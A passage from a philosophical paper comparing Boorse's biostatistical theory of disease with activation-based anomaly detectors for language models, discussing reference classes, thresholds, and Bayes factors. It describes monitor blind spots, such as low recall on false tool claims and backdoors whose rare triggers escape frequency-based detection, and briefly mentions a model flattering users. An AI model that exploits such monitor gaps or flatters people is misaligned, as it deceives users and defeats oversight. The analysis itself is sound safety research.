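| Goal | The individual's survival and reproduction | None |
| Deviations that count | Only low efficiency | Usually a large shift in any direction |
| Cut-off | A conventional distance below average | A conventional score, often set by a chosen false positive rate |
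| Thing judged | A lasting state of a part | The network's activation for one input or example |

The detectors and the statistical theory of malfunction both apply a conventional cut-off to a distribution over a reference class. Ruff and colleagues' rule for anomalies, p⁺(x) ≤ τ, resembles the theory's rule for disease. But p⁺ measures how common an activation is, while e measures how well a part does its job, and the two can be completely unrelated.

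For example, suppose a later layer uses one unit's output as a measure of how strongly a request resembles a harmful one. For harmful requests in the reference data, the output averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Two new harmful requests produce outputs of 4 and 16. Each is three standard deviations from the mean, so each adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. The weak signal may let a harmful request through, whereas the strong one makes the request easier to recognise. Under Boorse's theory, only the weak signal would be a deficiency.

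An engineer could make the detector one-sided by flagging only low outputs, but would first have to know that low outputs are worse. Li and colleagues used a bell-curve example to show how much such knowledge can help, and that it cannot be learned from familiar data alone. In Boorse's theory, the goal determines which outputs are worse. More blood reaching the muscles when they need it helps a person survive, so a reduced supply is a defect and an unusually good one is not.

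A detector scores what happened on one input, whereas Boorse's theory concerns whether a part is ready to work. A network has a backdoor even when no trigger is present, just as a person has haemophilia even when not wounded. However, Boorse requires readiness only on typical occasions. Wounds are typical, but a secret trigger may occur once in a million inputs, so his definition, applied literally, might classify a network with a well-hidden backdoor as healthy.

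A detector that followed Boorse more closely would measure how much each component contributes to correct or harmless answers, then flag components that contribute unusually little. Its developers would need to know which answers are correct or harmless, at least for the cases used to measure the contribution. Developers turn to activation-based detectors largely because they lack that information when the system is running. This is a practical reason to use the cruder criterion, but it does not make it a better account of malfunction.

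Defects that everyone shares are a problem for the statistical theory itself. Boorse can count tooth decay as a disease because each tooth has a typical function and no particular spot is usually decayed. Lung irritation from pollution is harder to count because it may affect everyone's lungs evenly, so he suggests also including any limit on functional ability that environmental agents cause. This addition still excludes a universal genetic disease. All copies of a released model have the same weights, so a fault from training is similarly universal among them. Detecting it would require a wider reference class or a standard other than frequency.

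The choice of reference class can also change the verdict on an individual. A haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) of 39 per cent is inside the usual range for women and below it for men. Boorse defends his classes as natural groups with a common design, but critics reply that some classes seem wrong only because we already know who is ill. If people with untreated diabetes were a reference class, poor insulin production would count as normal because it is typical among them. Boorse has also considered judging all adults by the standard of young ones, which would make normal ageing pathological. An engineer has even more freedom, because prompts do not divide into natural classes as people do by age and sex. The engineer must decide whether to give Swahili conversations their own class, group them with English ones or leave them out of the reference data, and this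 choice can determine whether the detector flags them.

### A faulty part in a working whole

Some critics think that even Boorse's criterion counts too much as disease. Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, agrees that a disorder requires some part of the body to fail at its biological function, but argues that the failure must also harm the person. His counterexamples to Boorse include healthy carriers of a disease, benign mutations, and *situs inversus totalis*, in which the internal organs mirror their usual arrangement.

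Wakefield accuses Boorse of conflating having a diseased part with having a disorder. Boorse replies that medicine makes no such distinction, since anyone with a diseased lung has a lung disease and is not perfectly healthy. He denies that mirror-image organs are a failure of function, and says that medicine does classify carriers such as Typhoid Mary as having a disorder. He also accepts that, to a pathologist, nobody is entirely normal, since even one dead cell is trivial pathology.

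The dispute matters to a developer who has to act on a flag. Suppose a unit that used to help a network detect edges now always outputs zero, but other units compensate and every answer stays the same. On Boorse's view the network has a minor defect, but on Wakefield's reasoning it would be disordered only if the defect caused some harm. A strange activation may also come from a part that works well, so a detector that measures only strangeness can't establish that there is a defect or that it does harm.

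### Rarity as evidence

A developer can reply that rarity can be a sign of malfunction without defining it. Medicine often relies on such signs. Boorse (2022), in *The Meaning of Clinical Normality*, points out that most clinical tests measure function only indirectly. Creatinine is a waste product with no function of its own, and doctors measure it in blood because healthy kidneys remove it. A high level is evidence of kidney trouble, but it isn't what kidney failure consists in.

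Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose take a similar position in their work on "quirky" language models. They state the link between anomalous internal activity and unwanted behaviour as a hypothesis, so experiments can refute it. Their mixed results therefore count against anomalous activity as a reliable sign of malfunction, but do not affect what malfunction means.

Rarity is evidence of failure only if failures are more likely than acceptable cases to be rare. Let F stand for a failure, A for an acceptable case and R for a flag. Bayes' theorem gives

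Pr(F | R) / Pr(A | R) = [Pr(R | F) / Pr(R | A)] × [Pr(F) / Pr(A)]

The last fraction is the odds of failure before the flag, and the one in square brackets is the factor by which the flag changes those odds. If the factor is greater than 1, the flag makes failure more likely. If it is less than 1, the flag makes failure less likely. (The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common failures are, as the Swahili calculation showed.)

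Feng and colleagues' monitor for Gemma 2 flagged 64.7 per cent of jailbreaks and 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations. If every conversation is one or the other, a flag multiplies the odds of a jailbreak by about 65. The monitor flagged only 2.7 per cent of false claims about tools, so a flag multiplies the odds of a false claim, relative to a familiar safe conversation, by only 2.7. It also flagged 98.4 per cent of harmless Swahili conversations. If those were the only acceptable conversations, a flag would multiply the odds of a jailbreak by about 0.66, which would be a slight reason to think the conversation was acceptable.

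Real traffic would be mixed, so suppose a share s of acceptable conversations are in Swahili and the rest are familiar. The monitor then flags a share 0.01(1 − s) + 0.984s of acceptable conversations. When s exceeds about 1.7 per cent, this rate passes 2.7 per cent and a flag becomes evidence against a false claim about tools. For jailbreaks, this reversal would happen only when s exceeds about 65 per cent. In the same traffic, a flag can therefore be good evidence of a jailbreak but misleading evidence of a false claim about tools.

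People who treat rarity as evidence of malfunction can also change their minds about a particular case. Once a reviewer learns that a conversation scored high because it was in Swahili, and finds that the assistant behaved well, the score no longer gives any reason to suspect misconduct. Boorse similarly says that a blood test value outside the usual range is compatible with complete health. Anyone who defined malfunction by the score would still have to call the harmless Swahili answer a malfunction.

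### When a threshold becomes the definition

The evidential reply describes what developers may believe about a detector, but they can use it differently in practice. If no other finding can overturn the detector's result, its threshold becomes the working definition of malfunction. This might happen because nobody reviews the flags, or because reviewers can judge a case only by its score.

Catita, Águas and Morgado (2020), in *Normality in medicine*, cite World Health Organization criteria that define anaemia in men as fewer than 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood, or a haematocrit below 39 per cent. Haemoglobin carries oxygen, so these measurements are much more closely tied to a bodily function than an activation distance is to a network's purpose. Even so, some people below these thresholds have no symptoms. Catita and colleagues argue that the central question is still how to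 show that a value outside the range means a loss of function.

A definition based on detection can also change how common a fault seems to be. In Boorse's example, pathologists who look for a particular kind of lung damage find emphysema in as much as half the population, while a health survey that counted adults whose doctors had told them they had it found 18 in every 1,000. He thinks the two sources use the word differently. A developer who counted false claims about tools only when Feng and colleagues' monitor flagged them would make a larger mistake, since at 2.7 per cent recall the monitor flags about one such claim in 37.

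The word "anomaly" makes it easier to mistake rarity for malfunction. Boorse argues that "normal" means typical in one way or another, and that any approval it conveys comes from what people already believe about the subject. He compares it to "common" among coin collectors, who hear it as "worthless" because they value rare coins. People in security work hear "anomalous" as "dangerous" for a similar reason, so when an engineer reports an anomaly, colleagues may assume it is a fault.

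A developer can block unusual inputs automatically without defining malfunction as rarity. For example, a news summariser can be made to decline a recipe as a precaution, without any claim that the summary would have been bad. Ganguly and colleagues treat an atypical prompt as a *potential* threat, which is also compatible with using rarity as evidence. A developer does adopt rarity as the definition by counting every blocked prompt as an attack without checking what it asked for.

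Doctors can tie a test's threshold more closely to disease if they have a more reliable way to diagnose the condition. They measure how many cases each threshold catches and how many healthy people it flags, then choose a *decision limit* by weighing the harm from missed cases against the harm from false alarms. Boorse distinguishes such limits, which researchers have worked out for prostate tests, from ordinary reference ranges. Developers could choose detector thresholds in the same way, but they would need labelled failures. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of familiar conversations is a reference range, and developers can't tell from it how many failures lie on either side.

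### Does a trusted set supply a standard?

Another reply is that a detector with a trusted set is not purely statistical. A reviewer approved the examples in that set, so a high score indicates a departure from accepted conduct, not merely from common conduct.

Laboratories also judge who seems healthy before they do the statistics. Boorse explains that to find the reference range for a blood test, they measure people who appear healthy and usually take the central 95 per cent of the results. They leave out anyone who is obviously ill, however many such people there are.

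Checking the reference data can therefore change what a detector flags. If reviewers remove every false claim about tools from that data, those claims do not help define what is usual. The detector might then keep flagging them even if half of next month's conversations contained one. Engineers who screen unvetted training data with spectral signatures have no such protection. They have to assume that the faulty group is the smaller one, so they use frequency in place of a standard for what counts as faulty.

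But a statistical threshold excludes some of the cases a reviewer has approved. A laboratory that sets its normal range as the central 95 per cent of results from people selected for their health puts 5 per cent of those people outside the range. With 20 independent tests, about 64 per cent of healthy people would have at least one result outside the range. Boorse calls the 5 per cent arbitrary, since there is no reason to think that exactly this share of the sample has a hidden disease. Likewise, an engineer who fits a detector to 1,000 approved conversations and sets the threshold at 1 per cent will flag about ten conversations that the reviewer accepted.

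The ten are unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose five of the approved conversations are in verse and, because verse is so rare in the set, have the five highest scores. The detector flags all five, although the reviewer approved them as fully as the others. Unlike approval, the score has degrees, so how often a kind of acceptable conduct appears in the trusted set still affects whether it counts as normal.

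Catita and colleagues report a related objection to Boorse from Koeslag, who argues that if the same percentage of people fell outside the normal range for every function, all diseases would be equally common. This is a fair objection to using reference ranges to define disease, but Boorse denies that they define it. It applies more directly to a detector whose threshold flags 1 per cent of the reference data for every model. A good model and a terrible one would both have 1 per cent of their reference activations flagged, so the developer could not use the percentage to tell them apart.

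A reviewer who approves some examples also doesn't thereby reject all others. Someone who accepts a thousand English conversations has not judged any in Swahili. A developer could forbid everything that reviewers have not checked, but an unfamiliar input would then be unacceptable because of the developer's rule, not because unfamiliarity is a malfunction.

The approval may also cover less than the detector measures, because a reviewer usually sees only the answers, not the computation behind them, as in ARC's paperclip example.

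### Purpose or frequency?

A teleological critic would say that all these difficulties come from looking for a standard in a distribution. An engineer who builds the first machine of its kind has no others to compare it with, but she can tell it is broken if it does not do what she built it to do. The critic can also use Boorse's own examples. Haemophilia and red hair are both rare, so rarity cannot explain why only haemophilia is a disease. The explanation is that clotting helps people survive, whereas having brown hair instead of red does not.

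Defenders of statistics can reasonably answer that a thing's purpose rarely settles how well it must serve that purpose. Human eyes are for seeing, and cats see much better than we do in the dark, but Boorse points out that we don't all have night blindness, because the relevant standard is the level typical of humans. Similarly, if a language model's stated purpose is to give accurate answers and it gets one date in 500 wrong, we can't tell from that purpose whether it is working badly or about as well as such models can. Comparing it with similar models would be a reasonable way to find out.

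Frequency can also help researchers discover what a part is for. Developers say what they want from a network, but nobody writes down the purpose of each unit. Physiologists faced a similar problem with organs, and on Boorse's account they describe an organ's function as what it typically contributes in a species. He can also explain why typical functioning is usually good functioning, since natural selection established it and keeps it fairly uniform.

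Training partly resembles natural selection, in that it favours weights that reduce errors on the training data. This gives some reason to expect common computations to work well on similar tasks, and it is probably the best argument for treating typical activations as a sign of health. The argument is weaker where a bad habit reduces training errors, as with the code-search model's reliance on the word "filename".

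The critic can accept Boorse's statistics, since they measure performance against a goal. But choosing the goal is harder for a network than for an organism. Boorse concedes that an organism's highest goals depend to some extent on a biologist's interests, and he settles on survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks seem to use them. Language models have no equivalent textbook, and when a model flatters someone instead of telling the truth, the same computation might reduce training error, please the user and break the developer's rules. Boorse's method could measure how efficiently the computation serves any one goal, but only after somebody had chosen that goal.
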